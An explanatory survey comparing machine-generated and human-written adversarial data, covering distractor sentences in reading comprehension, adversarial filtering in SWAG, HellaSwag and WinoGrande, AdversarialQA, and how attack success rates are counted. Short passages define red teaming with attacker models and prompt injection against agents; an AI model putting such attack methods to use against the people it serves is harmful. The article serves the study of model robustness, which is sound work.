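# Machine-Generated and Human-Written Adversarial Training Data: Cost and Quality Compared

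## Hard examples and how people and machines produce them

Adversarial training data is a collection of inputs that a machine-learning model handles wrongly, which developers gather to train the model to handle them better. The inputs can come from people who try to make the model fail, or from programs, which produce more text, faster and usually for much less money. Developers have used both kinds, first on small models that answer questions about a paragraph and later on chat assistants and agents (language models that carry out tasks with software tools). Studies disagree about whether machine-generated data can replace human-written data, partly because researchers use "good" for several different properties of an example and partly because of how they count successful attacks.

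### One paragraph, two answers

In a reading-comprehension task, a model receives a paragraph and a question and has to pick out the words in the paragraph that answer it. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) uses a paragraph about American football in which John Elway wins Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. Asked for the name of the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, the model correctly answered "John Elway". Jia and Liang then added one sentence to the end of the paragraph: "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." This sentence is about a different game and gives a jersey number rather than an age, so the right answer is still Elway, but the model changed its answer to "Jeff Dean".

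The longer paragraph and its question form an adversarial example, which is an input someone wrote or chose because a given model handles it wrongly. Here a program did most of the writing. It swapped words in the question for opposites or related words, added a stock fake answer and turned the result into a statement. Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, then corrected the grammar.

People left to themselves tend to write adversarial examples differently. *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation*, from 2021, includes a passage about the Rhine in which the generally accepted length used to be 1,230 kilometres, someone found the error in 2010, and the confirmed length is 1,232. A crowdworker left the passage unchanged and asked for the correct length, and the model answered 1,230. An adversarial example that a person composes like this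 is a human-written break.

The person who wrote the Rhine question could see at once whether it had worked, an arrangement that researchers call having a model in the loop. Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Beat the AI*, describe the cycle. The writer reads a passage, types a question and highlights the answer. The model answers too, and the software measures how far the two answers share words. If the overlap score is above 40%, the model wins and the writer has to try again. (The threshold is loose on purpose, so that "New York City" still counts as a win for the model when the writer highlighted "New York".)

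The next step is adversarial training, in which developers add such examples, with the right answers, to the model's training data. A model trained on thousands of Jeff Dean paragraphs should then answer them correctly, but it may do so by relying on a shortcut. If the distracting sentence always comes last and always names the same man, the model can score well by ignoring the last sentence and never answering "Jeff Dean". Jia and Liang suspected that their retrained model had learned to do roughly this.

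An annotation artifact is a pattern, left by the way someone wrote the examples, that lets a model guess the answer without understanding the text. The term comes from *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018), which studied human-written examples. Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or is neutral to it. Crowdworkers who had to contradict a sentence often used words like "nobody" or "never", so a model can guess "contradiction" from those words without reading the first sentence. Newer models don't remove these patterns from old data, and *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still reports the same words among the giveaways for contradiction.

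### Where the examples come from

The most direct way to get hard examples is to pay people to write them. Writers start with a set of passages or tasks and a live model to attack. They spend a good deal of time producing a fairly small set of examples that make the model fail. Other people then check these examples.

In adversarial filtering, a language model writes many false alternatives to genuine text, and a second model classifies text as genuine or false. The method keeps the alternatives that the second model fails to identify as false, usually as wrong options in multiple-choice questions. *SWAG* (2018), by Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, and its successor *HellaSwag* (2019), by Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, both use this method.

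Generators that imitate human attackers need people mainly at the start, to write adversarial examples. A language model learns from these examples, then uses new passages to write a much larger set in the same style. Each new example's answer or label is also machine-generated and may be wrong. *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it* (Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues, 2023) uses this method, as does the paper with the Rhine question.

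In the last method, an attacker model writes attacks on a target model, and a judge (a person, a rule or another model) decides whether each one succeeded. The attacker gets a reward for each success. This produces both a set of attacks and an attacker that can write more on demand. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) bases the reward on how harmful the target's reply is. Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its failures before others do. Some developers train the target at the same time and reward each model for beating the other, a setup called self-play.

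Text from any of these programs is called synthetic adversarial data, but people contribute to it too. Crowdworkers corrected the grammar of the Jeff Dean sentence, people check the output of the filters, and a generator that imitates human-written adversarial examples needs someone to pay for those examples first.

### Four meanings of quality

An example has to be valid, meaning that the recorded answer is right and a careful person could reach it. This is easy to ensure with pictures, because a picture of a cat still shows a cat after a faint change to its pixels. Jia and Liang point out that changing even one word of a text can drastically alter its meaning. The recorded answer may then be wrong. Label noise is the share of examples whose recorded answer is wrong.

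Checking validity takes judgement. Bartolo and colleagues gave each question in their test sets to three other people and kept it if at least one of them gave a matching answer. They concede that this rule can throw out sound questions, since a question that all three people get wrong may just be hard. For a chat assistant, a request is valid only if the assistant ought to refuse it. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found a request for tips on using adult dating apps in a published set of "harmful" prompts, though answering it is not a failure.

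The example also has to fool the model, and whether it does depends on the model. A question that fools this year's model may be easy for the next. Even the same model, retrained on the same data from a different random start, may answer it correctly.

Variety also matters, because a thousand versions of one trick teach a model only about that trick. Machines tend to repeat themselves in this way. When Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, had the language model GPT-4 write contradictions, more than 10,000 of them contained the phrase "swimming in a pool". The phrase is also an artifact, since it nearly always signals a contradiction.

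Finally, training on the example should help a model resist later attacks. Researchers test this by training one copy of a model with the examples and one without, then exposing both to attacks that neither has seen. Sinha and colleagues treat this as the primary measure, and validity, success rate and likeness to real attacks as proxies that may mislead. Resisting the next batch of attacks from the same program is a much weaker result than resisting attacks from a new group of people.

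A source of examples can do well on one of these properties and badly on the others, as a made-up case shows. Suppose a program writes 100 questions with recorded answers, and the model disagrees with the recorded answer on 90 of them, for an apparent success rate of 90%. Checkers then find that the recorded answer is wrong in 30 of the 90 cases, which leaves 60 real failures. If the other ten questions are sound, 70% of the examples are valid. The set has hardly any variety, because 54 of the 60 real failures use the Jeff Dean trick with the sentence at the end. It is also of almost no use in training, because the model learns to resist that trick but is fooled as easily as before when the sentence is moved to the beginning. Training on the set may even do harm, because the model will also learn from the 30 wrong answers unless someone removes them.

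Suppose people write 100 questions for the same model. It fails on only 20, checkers confirm 18 of those, and the 18 use a dozen different ideas. By the first count this source does poorly, yet its 18 breaks might help training more than the program's 60, or they might be too few to matter. These numbers are invented, and others could favor the program, for example if the writers kept reusing one idea. But they show why the price per question means little without the price per example that is both valid and useful.

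### Counting successes

The standard measure of how often people fool a model is the validated model error rate, the share of human attempts that fool the model and that other people confirm as valid. In the invented case above it is 18%, not 20%. *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* defines the rate for question answering and adds a version that averages over writers. Suppose one writer has 10 confirmed breaks in 50 attempts and another has 3 in 5. Pooling their attempts gives 13 out of 55, or 24%, while averaging their individual rates of 20% and 60% gives 40%. Averaging over writers stops a few very productive writers from deciding the result, but it also gives a lot of weight to someone who made five attempts.

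Studies of assistants and agents mostly report an attack success rate, a term with two meanings that people often confuse. The rate per attempt is the share of attacks that succeed, while the rate per scenario is the share of scenarios (goals that an attacker might have) in which at least one attack succeeds. For example, if attackers make 50 attempts at each of 20 scenarios, and 30 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, spread over 12 scenarios, the attack success rate is 3% per attempt and 60% per scenario.

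The gap grows with the number of attempts. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which p is 1% and K is 392, which makes the chance 98%. A program can make that many attempts in the time a person takes to type a few. A success rate per scenario therefore favours whichever side made more attempts. A fair comparison needs the same K for both, or at least a baseline that sends the plain request K times.

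The share of attempts that fail can't be reliably converted into the share of scenarios with at least one failure, or the reverse. Two systems could both fail on 20% of attempts, one by always failing in two scenarios out of ten and never in the rest, the other by failing one time in five in every scenario. After ten independent attempts per scenario, the first would have failed at least once in 20% of scenarios and the second in about 89%.

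The judge makes errors as well. Let a be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge correctly counts and f the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected reported rate is t × a + f × (1 − a). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both have a true rate of 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The judge overcounts successes on one system and undercounts them on the other, so the reported rates are 60% and 46%. The same can happen between two methods of attack on one system. This is a real worry when one method produces ordinary sentences and the other produces strings of odd characters, because the target may reply to those strings with nonsense that the judge counts as compliance.

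### What different kinds of study can show

Some researchers build a test from filtered machine-written text and measure how well people and successive models do on it. This gives evidence about whether the examples are valid and how long they stay hard, but little about their value in training. Training experiments measure that value directly. Researchers train copies of one model on different data and attack every copy, so that differences between the copies can be attributed to the data. Results from a small question-answering model may still not carry over to a chat assistant.

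In another design, people and algorithms attack the same target, which may be a text classifier (a model that sorts text into categories), a dialogue assistant or a defended agent. The usual attack on agents is prompt injection, which uses instructions meant to take over a model, often placed in text that the model reads while working for someone else. If both sides also get the same judge and a similar number of tries, researchers can fairly compare how often each side succeeds and what it finds. This comparison doesn't show whether the attacks would make good training data.

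Public attack platforms, where anyone may try to break a model, supply much larger records. But attackers decide for themselves whether to take part, what to target and when to stop, so a platform's success rate depends partly on who took part. Developers' reports on training with machine-written attacks come closest to practice because they concern models that people use. However, a developer may well change several things between versions, and an outsider cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the machine-written attacks unless there is also a copy of the model trained on human-written attacks alone.

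## Datasets built by filtering machine-written text

Adversarial filtering began as a way to remove annotation artifacts, such as the patterns that crowdworkers leave in wrong answers. To avoid these patterns in SWAG, a large multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, Zellers and colleagues took the right answers from existing text and used a language model and a filter to produce the wrong ones.

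The items come from pairs of consecutive video captions. A model reads the first caption and the subject of the second, then picks the most likely of four endings. The right ending is the rest of the second caption, so nobody has to write it. In one item, a woman takes a seat at a piano on stage. In the right ending she nervously sets her fingers on the keys, and in one wrong ending she sits on a bench while her sister plays with a doll.

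### How the filter works

Zellers and colleagues trained a language model on novels and video captions and used it to generate 1,023 different endings for each item. At any moment, nine of these are in use as the item's wrong endings, and the other 1,014 are in reserve.

Each round starts by randomly splitting the items, 80% for training and 20% for testing. A filter model learns from the training items to tell real endings from generated ones. It then scores the endings of the test items, giving higher scores to endings that look more real. A wrong ending counts as easy if it scores below the real ending of the same item. For each test item, the algorithm replaces two easy endings with two from the reserve, each scoring higher than the one it replaces.

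Here is one round for an invented item, with three wrong endings instead of nine. The caption is "A man sets a pan on the stove. He".

| Ending | Score | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| cracks an egg into it (real) | 0.70 | stays |
| sets the stove on the egg | 0.20 | makes way for "pours the pan into a bowl" (0.75) |
| waves the pan at the snow | 0.45 | makes way for "opens the oven with a spoon" (0.50) |
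| stirs the lid of the stove | 0.80 | stays |

Two wrong endings score below 0.70, so both are easy. The swap moves the real ending from second to third of four. The spoon ending is still easy at 0.50, but it only needed to score higher than the ending it replaced, which scored 0.45. A later round may remove it too.

The next round uses a new split and a newly trained filter model, which learns from the changed endings and may well detect the one that mentions the lid of the stove. In each round, the model scores only items it wasn't trained on in that round. The aim is a dataset on which the filter model does badly no matter how the items are divided into training and test sets. The rounds continue until the model's accuracy stops falling. For SWAG, it fell from about 60% to nearly chance.

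The filter combined four small models that assessed only the style of the text, which required no understanding of the events described. They used its length, word choice, short runs of words, the pattern of common words and parts of speech, and how predictable it was to a language model.

In the last step, a crowdworker saw the real ending and the five generated endings that had survived the filter, rated each as likely, unlikely or gibberish, and picked the best two. An item went into the dataset if the real ending was in the worker's top two, which happened 73.7% of the time. Generated endings were removed if the worker rated them gibberish or put them in the top two. The others could stay as wrong answers even if the worker rated them likely, and workers rated a third of all generated endings likely. Agreement was high on the first thousand items, and after that one worker checked each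 item.

SWAG contains about 113,000 questions and cost $23,000, or 20 cents per question. Five workers voting together got 88% right, while the best model got 59.2% and guessing would get 25%. SWAG also appears to have fewer artifacts than SNLI, a large human-written dataset for natural language inference. A simple program that uses only words and short phrases scored 29% on SWAG, compared with 67% on SNLI, where guessing the most common label gives 34%.

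### BERT and the second attempt

BERT, a language model that Google had trained on Wikipedia and books, soon scored over 86% on SWAG. It needed 64 training examples to pass the previous best model and about 16,000 to come near human accuracy.

In *HellaSwag*, Zellers and colleagues investigated how BERT reached 86.7% accuracy on SWAG. When they trained and tested it on the endings alone, without the captions, its accuracy fell to 74.8%. With the captions kept, shuffling the words within each ending lowered accuracy by less than ten points. With the captions removed and the words shuffled, BERT still scored 60.4%, more than the best model at SWAG's release had scored with captions and word order intact. The generated endings therefore still differed from real ones in ways unrelated to the situation, and BERT could detect differences that the four small filter models had missed.

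Zellers and colleagues tried the obvious fix, which was to use BERT itself as the filter. With endings from SWAG's old generator, BERT's accuracy levelled off at about 75% however long the filtering ran. When they replaced the generator with the first of OpenAI's GPT models, accuracy fell below 30%. A filter can only choose from the endings it is given, and the old generator produced too few that BERT misclassified as real.

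HellaSwag therefore used GPT as the generator and the larger version of BERT as the filter. It also added longer texts from WikiHow, a site of how-to articles, with up to three sentences of context. Filtering lowered BERT's accuracy to 35% on one-sentence WikiHow endings, 40% on two-sentence endings and only 50% on three-sentence endings, since a longer text gives the generator more chances to make mistakes. Those mistakes also help people. Before any human checking, they scored 93.5% on the two-sentence WikiHow items but only 60% on the much shorter video captions. Zellers and colleagues settled on two sentences and put the captions through several rounds of human checks, which raised human accuracy on the captions to 94%.

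When HellaSwag was released, people scored 95.6% on it and BERT scored 47.3%. Zellers and colleagues extrapolated from the models of the day and estimated that human-level accuracy would take about a billion hours of pretraining on one graphics processor, unless algorithms or hardware improved. They did improve, and in 2023 OpenAI reported 95.3% for GPT-4. *What the HellaSwag?* (Chizhov, Nee and colleagues, 2025) reports scores of 92% for Qwen 2.5 32B and about 87% for OLMo 2 32B, two models with downloadable weights that are small enough for a research group to run. HellaSwag can still separate small models from one another, but for years it has been of little use for comparing the best ones.

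### Filtering what people wrote

Filtering doesn't require machine-written text: *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) applied it to sentences written by crowdworkers. Its filter, AFLite, deletes easy items without replacing them, so it needs no generator or reserve of replacements.

The items follow an older test, the Winograd Schema Challenge, in which a small change to a sentence changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the suitcase because it is too large," "it" is the trophy, but changing "large" to "small" makes "it" the suitcase. Workers earned 40 cents for each pair of sentences they wrote, and were given a random word from a WikiHow article to keep them from repeating themselves. Three other workers checked each sentence, and about 53,000 of 77,000 passed.

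AFLite first trains RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT, on 6,000 of the items, then discards those items. RoBERTa turns each remaining item into a list of numbers that represents its content. In each round, 64 simple classifiers each learn from a random 10,000 of these lists and predict the answers to the rest. An item's score is the share of those predictions that are right. If 60 classifiers predict an item's answer and 48 are correct, the score is 0.8. The algorithm deletes the 500 highest-scoring items, provided each scores at least 0.75, and begins another round. It stops when a round finds fewer than 500 such items or when fewer than 10,000 items remain.

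Filtering left 12,282 items. In one deleted item, a monkey loved playing with balls but ignored blocks because it found "them" exciting. "Loved" and "exciting" are both positive words, so a classifier can link "them" to the balls without knowing anything about monkeys or toys. No single word reveals the answer, so a search for individual telltale words would have missed the pattern. Sakaguchi and colleagues report 94.0% accuracy for people on the filtered test items and 79.1% for RoBERTa.

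AFLite also removes some items that are easy for good reasons, because it cannot distinguish an item with a plain answer from one that contains a giveaway. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) applied it to SNLI. On the items that survived the strictest filtering, RoBERTa's accuracy dropped from 92.6% to 62.6%, which suggests it had been exploiting artifacts, but human accuracy also dropped, from 88.1% to 77.8%.

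### When the filter model changes

Researchers use a filter model to choose which questions a test contains, then use the test to rank models. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) checked whether the ranking depends on the filter. They used a variant of AFLite to filter the test items in four datasets, two for natural language inference and two for commonsense questions. They repeated this with each of 18 models as the filter, then tested all 18 on every filtered set.

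Filtering with stronger models made the tests harder for nearly every model. On MNLI, one of the inference datasets, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for random guessing.

On the inference datasets, a strong filter changed the models' rankings a lot. On the commonsense datasets, the better models still tended to rank higher, though their order varied with the filter. A model that shared its pretrained base with the filter usually fell several places and never rose. Some of this reordering is probably noise, as Phang and colleagues acknowledge, because when 18 models score between 35% and 45%, a few lucky answers are enough to change the order. But noise wouldn't explain why the model used for filtering so reliably drops in the rankings.

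HellaSwag is a partial counterexample, since BERT served as its filter and still got the highest score at release. BERT was far enough ahead of most of its rivals to stay ahead despite this disadvantage. Among more closely matched models, the disadvantage could change which one ranks first.

Phang and colleagues also looked at how well the original human labellers had agreed on each inference item. The stronger the filter, the lower the agreement on the items it kept. Some of these items are presumably hard and others ambiguous or mislabelled, since a filter that keeps whatever models get wrong will also keep items with wrong labels. Accuracy against a single recorded answer doesn't distinguish these cases.

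The first of these problems also affects data that people write against a live model. Phang and colleagues ran a smaller test on human-written adversarial examples, including Adversarial NLI, and found that the model the writers had attacked tended to do worse than its general strength would suggest. The test covered only two attacked models, so the comparison with filtering is loose. For both kinds of data, they recommend testing many models and not judging a dataset's difficulty by the model used to build it.

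### Flaws in the items themselves

Chizhov and colleagues used the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to annotate the 10,042 public validation items of HellaSwag. Claude marked almost 40% of the prompts as ungrammatical. It labeled at least one wrong ending as nonsensical in 84.5% of the items, but the right ending in only 1.5%. In 21.1% of the items, it rated some other ending as good as the official answer. Edwin Chen had earlier checked a sample of 300 items and found errors in 36%.

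Some of these problems come from human-written text. The bad prompts are concentrated in the video captions, which people wrote. Claude marked 95.7% of the caption prompts as bad, compared with 12.9% of the WikiHow prompts. GPT wrote only the wrong endings, though Chizhov and colleagues blame the GPT generator.

The labels are also less reliable than they look. In a later revision of the paper, retitled *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov and colleagues switched to a Gemini model as annotator, and the share of items with several right answers fell to 8%. They now regard that label as largely subjective. They also had two people label 100 items by hand. The two agreed on the best ending for 86 items, but they agreed on whether an item had an implausible wrong ending for only 40. With so little agreement about which endings are implausible, any estimate of how many there are will be imprecise.

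The critique also includes a test that needs no annotator. Chizhov and colleagues gave models the endings without the question, much as had been done to BERT on SWAG, and found that on average 68% of their choices stayed the same. That figure overstates the problem, because a model that is usually right both with and without the question must repeat many of its answers. Qwen 2.5 32B is right on 92% of the items with the question and on 70% without it, so it must give the same right answer on at least 62% of them, whatever use it makes of the question. The 70% is stronger evidence against the dataset, because guessing would give 25%. It shows that a current model can pick out most of the right endings without the question. The research group Epoch AI describes HellaSwag as resistant to the shallow heuristics that earlier models exploited, which may be fair for the models of 2019.

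The flaws raise some scores and lower others. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, scores 62% overall, 65% on items with a grammatical error in a wrong ending, and 52% on items with one in the right ending. According to the revised paper, which is milder in its verdict, HellaSwag still gives engineers a useful signal. WinoGrande does better on this check, and models score at chance on it without the question. This is expected when the two options are just names or objects from the sentence.

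Chizhov and colleagues also released a cleaned subset called GoldenSwag, with 1,525 of the 10,042 items. One cleaning step removed every item that at least seven of ten models had answered without seeing the question. This step is also adversarial filtering, with ten filter models instead of one, so the work of Phang and colleagues suggests caution when comparing those ten models on GoldenSwag.

The main benefit of filtering is volume. It produced SWAG's 113,000 questions and HellaSwag's 70,000 without anyone having to write wrong answers, and it kept out the telltale words that crowdworkers use. It doesn't clean up the text, and if anything it tends to keep odd endings that the filter model misclassifies.

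Filtering also doesn't create new kinds of difficulty. When Zellers and colleagues asked workers why the right SWAG ending was better than the one a model had wrongly chosen, about 54% of the reasons concerned the situation described. About another third were that the wrong ending was malformed or implausible in any context. A model can learn to reject such endings simply by getting better at judging English. The writer of the Rhine question in the previous section planned to mislead the reader by putting an outdated figure next to its correction. Filtering involves no such plan, though it may happen to select a generated ending that works in a similar way.

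### Testing and training

Almost everything above concerns testing models rather than training them. Neither the SWAG nor the HellaSwag paper compares a model trained on filtered machine text with one trained on adversarial examples written by people.

The two papers report a few results on training, and they aren't encouraging. Zellers and colleagues made more than 25,000 extra training questions from cases where a worker had ranked a generated ending best and the real one second, with the generated ending as the right answer. The best model scored 58.5% with these questions and 59.2% without them. BERT trained on SWAG scored only 34.6% on HellaSwag, 12 points below a copy trained on HellaSwag itself, and its 28% on the WikiHow items was close to chance. The how-to articles were new to it, which explains some of the loss. But the task and format were the same, and tens of thousands of filtered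 examples had taught BERT little that carried over to a different generator and text source.

WinoGrande shows more directly that filtering can remove what a model needs to learn a task. RoBERTa reached 79.1% after training on nearly 41,000 items, most of which AFLite had rejected. When Sakaguchi and colleagues trained it on only the 9,248 filtered training items, it did no better than chance. Training on 10,234 items that included the easy ones gave 74.7%. Some of what the filter removed may have been artifacts, but artifacts alone are unlikely to get a model to 74.7% on test items selected to lack them.

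Le Bras and colleagues make the best case for training on filtered data. They used AFLite to cut SNLI's 550,000 training examples to 182,000, trained RoBERTa on these, and tested it on data from other sources. One test has sentence pairs that share their words but differ in meaning. For example, "The judge near the lawyer slept" contains the phrase "the lawyer slept" but doesn't imply it. On pairs of this type, RoBERTa scored 28.2% after training on all of SNLI, 19.6% after training on a random 182,000 examples, and 46.3% after training on the filtered ones. On most of the other tests, the differences between the full and filtered sets were small, and neither set was consistently better.

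In a test with photographs, training on the full dataset worked better than training on a filtered subset. Le Bras and colleagues filtered ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, down to 40% of its size and tested an image classifier on pictures that earlier classifiers had failed on. The classifier scored 10.4% when trained on the filtered pictures, 8.5% when trained on a random 40%, and 20.6% when trained on all of ImageNet. Filtered examples may be better than random ones for a developer who can use only a fixed number, but one who already has the easy examples would need a good reason to discard them.

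## Training experiments with machine-written questions

In *Training Question Answering Models From Synthetic Data*, Puri, Spring and colleagues (2020) trained a model only on synthetic questions and answers and tested it on SQuAD, the standard collection of crowdsourced questions about Wikipedia passages. It did better than a model trained on SQuAD's own human-written questions. However, SQuAD's crowdworkers were not trying to fool a model, and questions that people wrote for that purpose proved harder to replace with machine-written ones.

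### AdversarialQA

The human-written dataset usually used for comparison is AdversarialQA, which Bartolo and colleagues collected with the write-and-retry cycle described in the first section. Crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote questions against three models trained on SQuAD, namely BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa. BiDAF is older and much weaker than BERT. The dataset has 10,000 training questions and 2,000 validation and test questions for each model, or 36,000 in all.

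Each task paid $2 and asked the worker for up to five questions that the model would answer incorrectly. Tasks took about nine minutes on average against BiDAF and eleven or twelve against BERT and RoBERTa. Workers succeeded on 59% of tries against BiDAF, 47% against BERT and 44% against RoBERTa. The researchers checked each new worker's practice work by hand, kept sampling everyone's questions afterwards, and discarded all of a worker's questions if the pass rate fell below 80%. The project cost about $27,000, including the checks.

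Three other people tried to answer the validation and test questions as a check, and between 83% and 88% of the questions passed, with the lowest rate for those written against RoBERTa. The researchers removed the questions that failed but didn't check the training questions, so a similar share of those may be wrong or just very hard.

Scores on these tests are usually F1 scores, which give partial credit when the model's answer overlaps with the recorded one. Precision (P) is the share of words in the model's answer that also occur in the recorded answer, recall (R) is the share of words in the recorded answer that also occur in the model's, and F1 = 2PR / (P + R). If the recorded answer is "New York City" and the model's answer is "New York", precision is 100%, recall is 67% and F1 is 80%. A test's score is the average F1 over its questions, on a scale of 0 to 100.

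RoBERTa scored 22.1 F1 on test questions written to fool it when trained on 10,000 ordinary SQuAD questions, and 41.0 when trained on 10,000 questions written to fool it. Training on questions written to fool BiDAF, a weaker model, gave almost the same score, 39.9, so a training set can still be useful after a stronger model appears. On ordinary SQuAD questions, RoBERTa's score fell from 82.8 to 72.1 with the RoBERTa-fooling training set and to 80.0 with the BiDAF-fooling one. Adding SQuAD questions back to the training data removed the loss.

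### A generator in four stages

In 2021 Bartolo, by then working with Facebook AI Research, tried to generate more of these questions by machine. *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* describes a generator with four stages, and the team tested each stage separately.

The first stage selected passages, mostly from SQuAD, whose training set has nearly 19,000 of them. The generator had been trained on questions about only about 2,600 of these, so it wrote mainly about passages that were not in its training data. A second, larger run used other Wikipedia passages, excluding the few that shared an eight-word sequence with the test material.

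The second stage picks answers before any question is written. People often choose answers that a simple program would miss, and their choices often overlap. For example, one worker chose "Levi's Stadium" and another chose the stadium with its city and state. A program that lists names, dates and similar items found 30% of the answers that people had chosen. One that lists almost every noun phrase, number and adjective found 65%, but only 13% of its suggestions matched a human choice. The team trained a model to score every possible span of words in a passage, which found 44%, with 29% of its suggestions matching. The choice of answers also affected training results. On the BERT-fooling test, a model trained on questions about the answers selected this way scored 45.4 F1, compared with 35.4 for one trained on questions about the listed names, dates and similar items.

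In the third stage, BART, a language model suited to rewriting text, takes the passage and one answer and writes a question that has that answer. It learned to do this from 10,000 SQuAD questions and the 30,000 AdversarialQA training questions. Generating several questions per answer gave no improvement.

The team trained several versions of BART on different sets of human-written questions and read 30 generated questions from each. The version trained on SQuAD alone produced 27 valid questions. Versions trained only on adversarial questions produced between 21 and 23, depending on the set, and the version trained on both produced 28. Most of the invalid questions were grammatical, but their right answer wasn't the one BART had been given. For example, one passage was about the actors who had played the Master, a character in *Doctor Who*. The intended answer was Derek Jacobi, and BART generated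 the question "Who replaced John Simm as the Tenth Doctor?" Simm had played the Master, so the question has no answer.

With only thirty questions, even the difference between 28 and 23 could be luck. But the pattern is believable, because every version that imitated only adversarial questions did worse than the one that imitated ordinary ones. BART could copy the form of a hard question more easily than it could match the question to its answer.

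The fourth stage is meant to correct this. Six question-answering models, identical except for their random starting points, each answer every generated question. If at least five give the intended answer, the question stays as it is. Otherwise, if at least two agree with each other, their answer replaces the intended one. If no two agree, the question is discarded. This procedure can fix a good question that BART paired with the wrong answer, but it can also introduce errors. If two of the six models happened to answer the *Doctor Who* question with "Michelle Gomez", another actor in the passage, her name would go into the training data as the correct answer.

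BART copies the human attackers' style of question, but none of the four stages checks whether its questions fool a model. A question passes the filter most easily when all six models answer it as intended, and by the strict definition such a question isn't an adversarial example for any of them.

### Synthetic questions alone

The team then trained copies of RoBERTa on different datasets and tested each copy on human-written questions. The training sets in the synthetic rows below contain no human-written questions, though the generator was trained on some.

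| Training data | Questions | F1, ordinary SQuAD | F1, BERT-fooling | F1, RoBERTa-fooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (human) | 87,599 | 86.3 | 43.5 | 26.7 |
| SQuAD and AdversarialQA (human) | 117,599 | 86.9 | 65.3 | 54.2 |
| Synthetic, before filtering | 87,598 | 84.7 | 44.1 | 28.8 |
| Synthetic, filtered and relabelled | 380,785 | 87.0 | 58.7 | 45.9 |

On the test designed to fool BERT, models trained on unfiltered synthetic questions scored 21.2 F1 points lower than models trained on human-written ones, and barely higher than models trained on SQuAD. On ordinary SQuAD questions, the gap between synthetic and human data was less than three points. Filtering and relabelling the synthetic questions, and using many more of them, reduced the gap to 6.6 points on the BERT-fooling test and eliminated it on SQuAD.

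The table's last row has both cleaner questions and four times as many, but other runs help separate the two effects. Without filtering, 567,000 questions gave 45.4 F1 on the BERT-fooling test and a sample of 87,000 gave 45.6, so adding questions did not help by itself. More questions helped only once the answers were mostly right: with relabelling, 15,000 questions gave 45.5 and 529,000 gave 57.6. A stricter filter kept only the 250,000 questions that all six models had answered as intended. These gave 54.6, a large gain from questions that were easy for those models.

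Training the generator on human-written adversarial questions also improved the data it produced, regardless of later filtering. When the generator learned from 10,000 ordinary questions, a model trained on its output scored 32.3 F1 on the BERT-fooling test. When it learned from 10,000 BiDAF-fooling questions, the score was 43.8. Both cases used the same numbers of human and synthetic questions, which makes this one of the cleaner comparisons in the experiments.

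These comparisons favor human data because the AdversarialQA training and test questions came out of the same project, with the same instructions and the same models to beat. Some of the remaining 6.6 points may reflect familiarity with those workers' habits, so a test written by new attackers would be fairer.

### Synthetic questions on top of human ones

The team ran such a test, though for a different use of the data. It trained RoBERTa first on 314,811 synthetic questions and then on SQuAD and AdversarialQA. The synthetic data raised the best score on AdversarialQA by 3.7 F1 overall. It also raised scores on nine of the twelve datasets in MRQA, a collection that covers news, trivia, textbooks and other sources, so the benefit wasn't limited to one style of question.

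For the live test, a program assigned crowdworkers at random to one of four models without telling them which. They earned 20 cents per question and another 50 cents for each one that fooled the model and passed an expert's check. Each worker could ask at most 50 questions.

| RoBERTa trained on | Workers | Questions | Fooled, all questions pooled | Fooled, averaged over workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
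| SQuAD | 33 | 705 | 21.4% | 20.7% |
| SQuAD and AdversarialQA | 40 | 798 | 15.5% | 17.6% |
| The same and 314,811 synthetic questions | 32 | 820 | 6.7% | 8.8% |
| The same and about 1.5 million more | 30 | 769 | 9.2% | 12.3% |

Averaged over workers, the rate at which workers fooled the model fell by about three points with the 30,000 human-written adversarial questions in AdversarialQA, and by almost nine more, from 17.6% to 8.8%, with the synthetic questions made from them. With 30 to 40 workers per model, a few talented attackers in one group could shift these figures. But the nine-point drop is large and close to the pooled result, so luck seems unlikely to explain all of it. The rise to 12.3% after another 1.5 million questions is less certain, but it gives no reason to think that adding more questions would have helped.

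The result shows that a developer who already has AdversarialQA should generate more questions from it. The evidence on whether to use the generator or another round of crowdwork is only indirect, because no group in this experiment attacked a model trained on more human-written questions. The team points out that RoBERTa's scores began to level off after 5,000 or 6,000 human adversarial questions, and that going from 8,000 to 10,000 added just 0.5 F1.

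That flattening may apply only to adding more questions of the same kind. In Bartolo and colleagues' earlier experiments, RoBERTa scored 45.9 on the RoBERTa-fooling test after training on SQuAD and the 10,000 questions written against RoBERTa. It scored 52.7 when the training data also included the 20,000 questions written against BiDAF and BERT. A new round of questions against an improved model might therefore have raised scores more than the last 2,000 questions of an old round.

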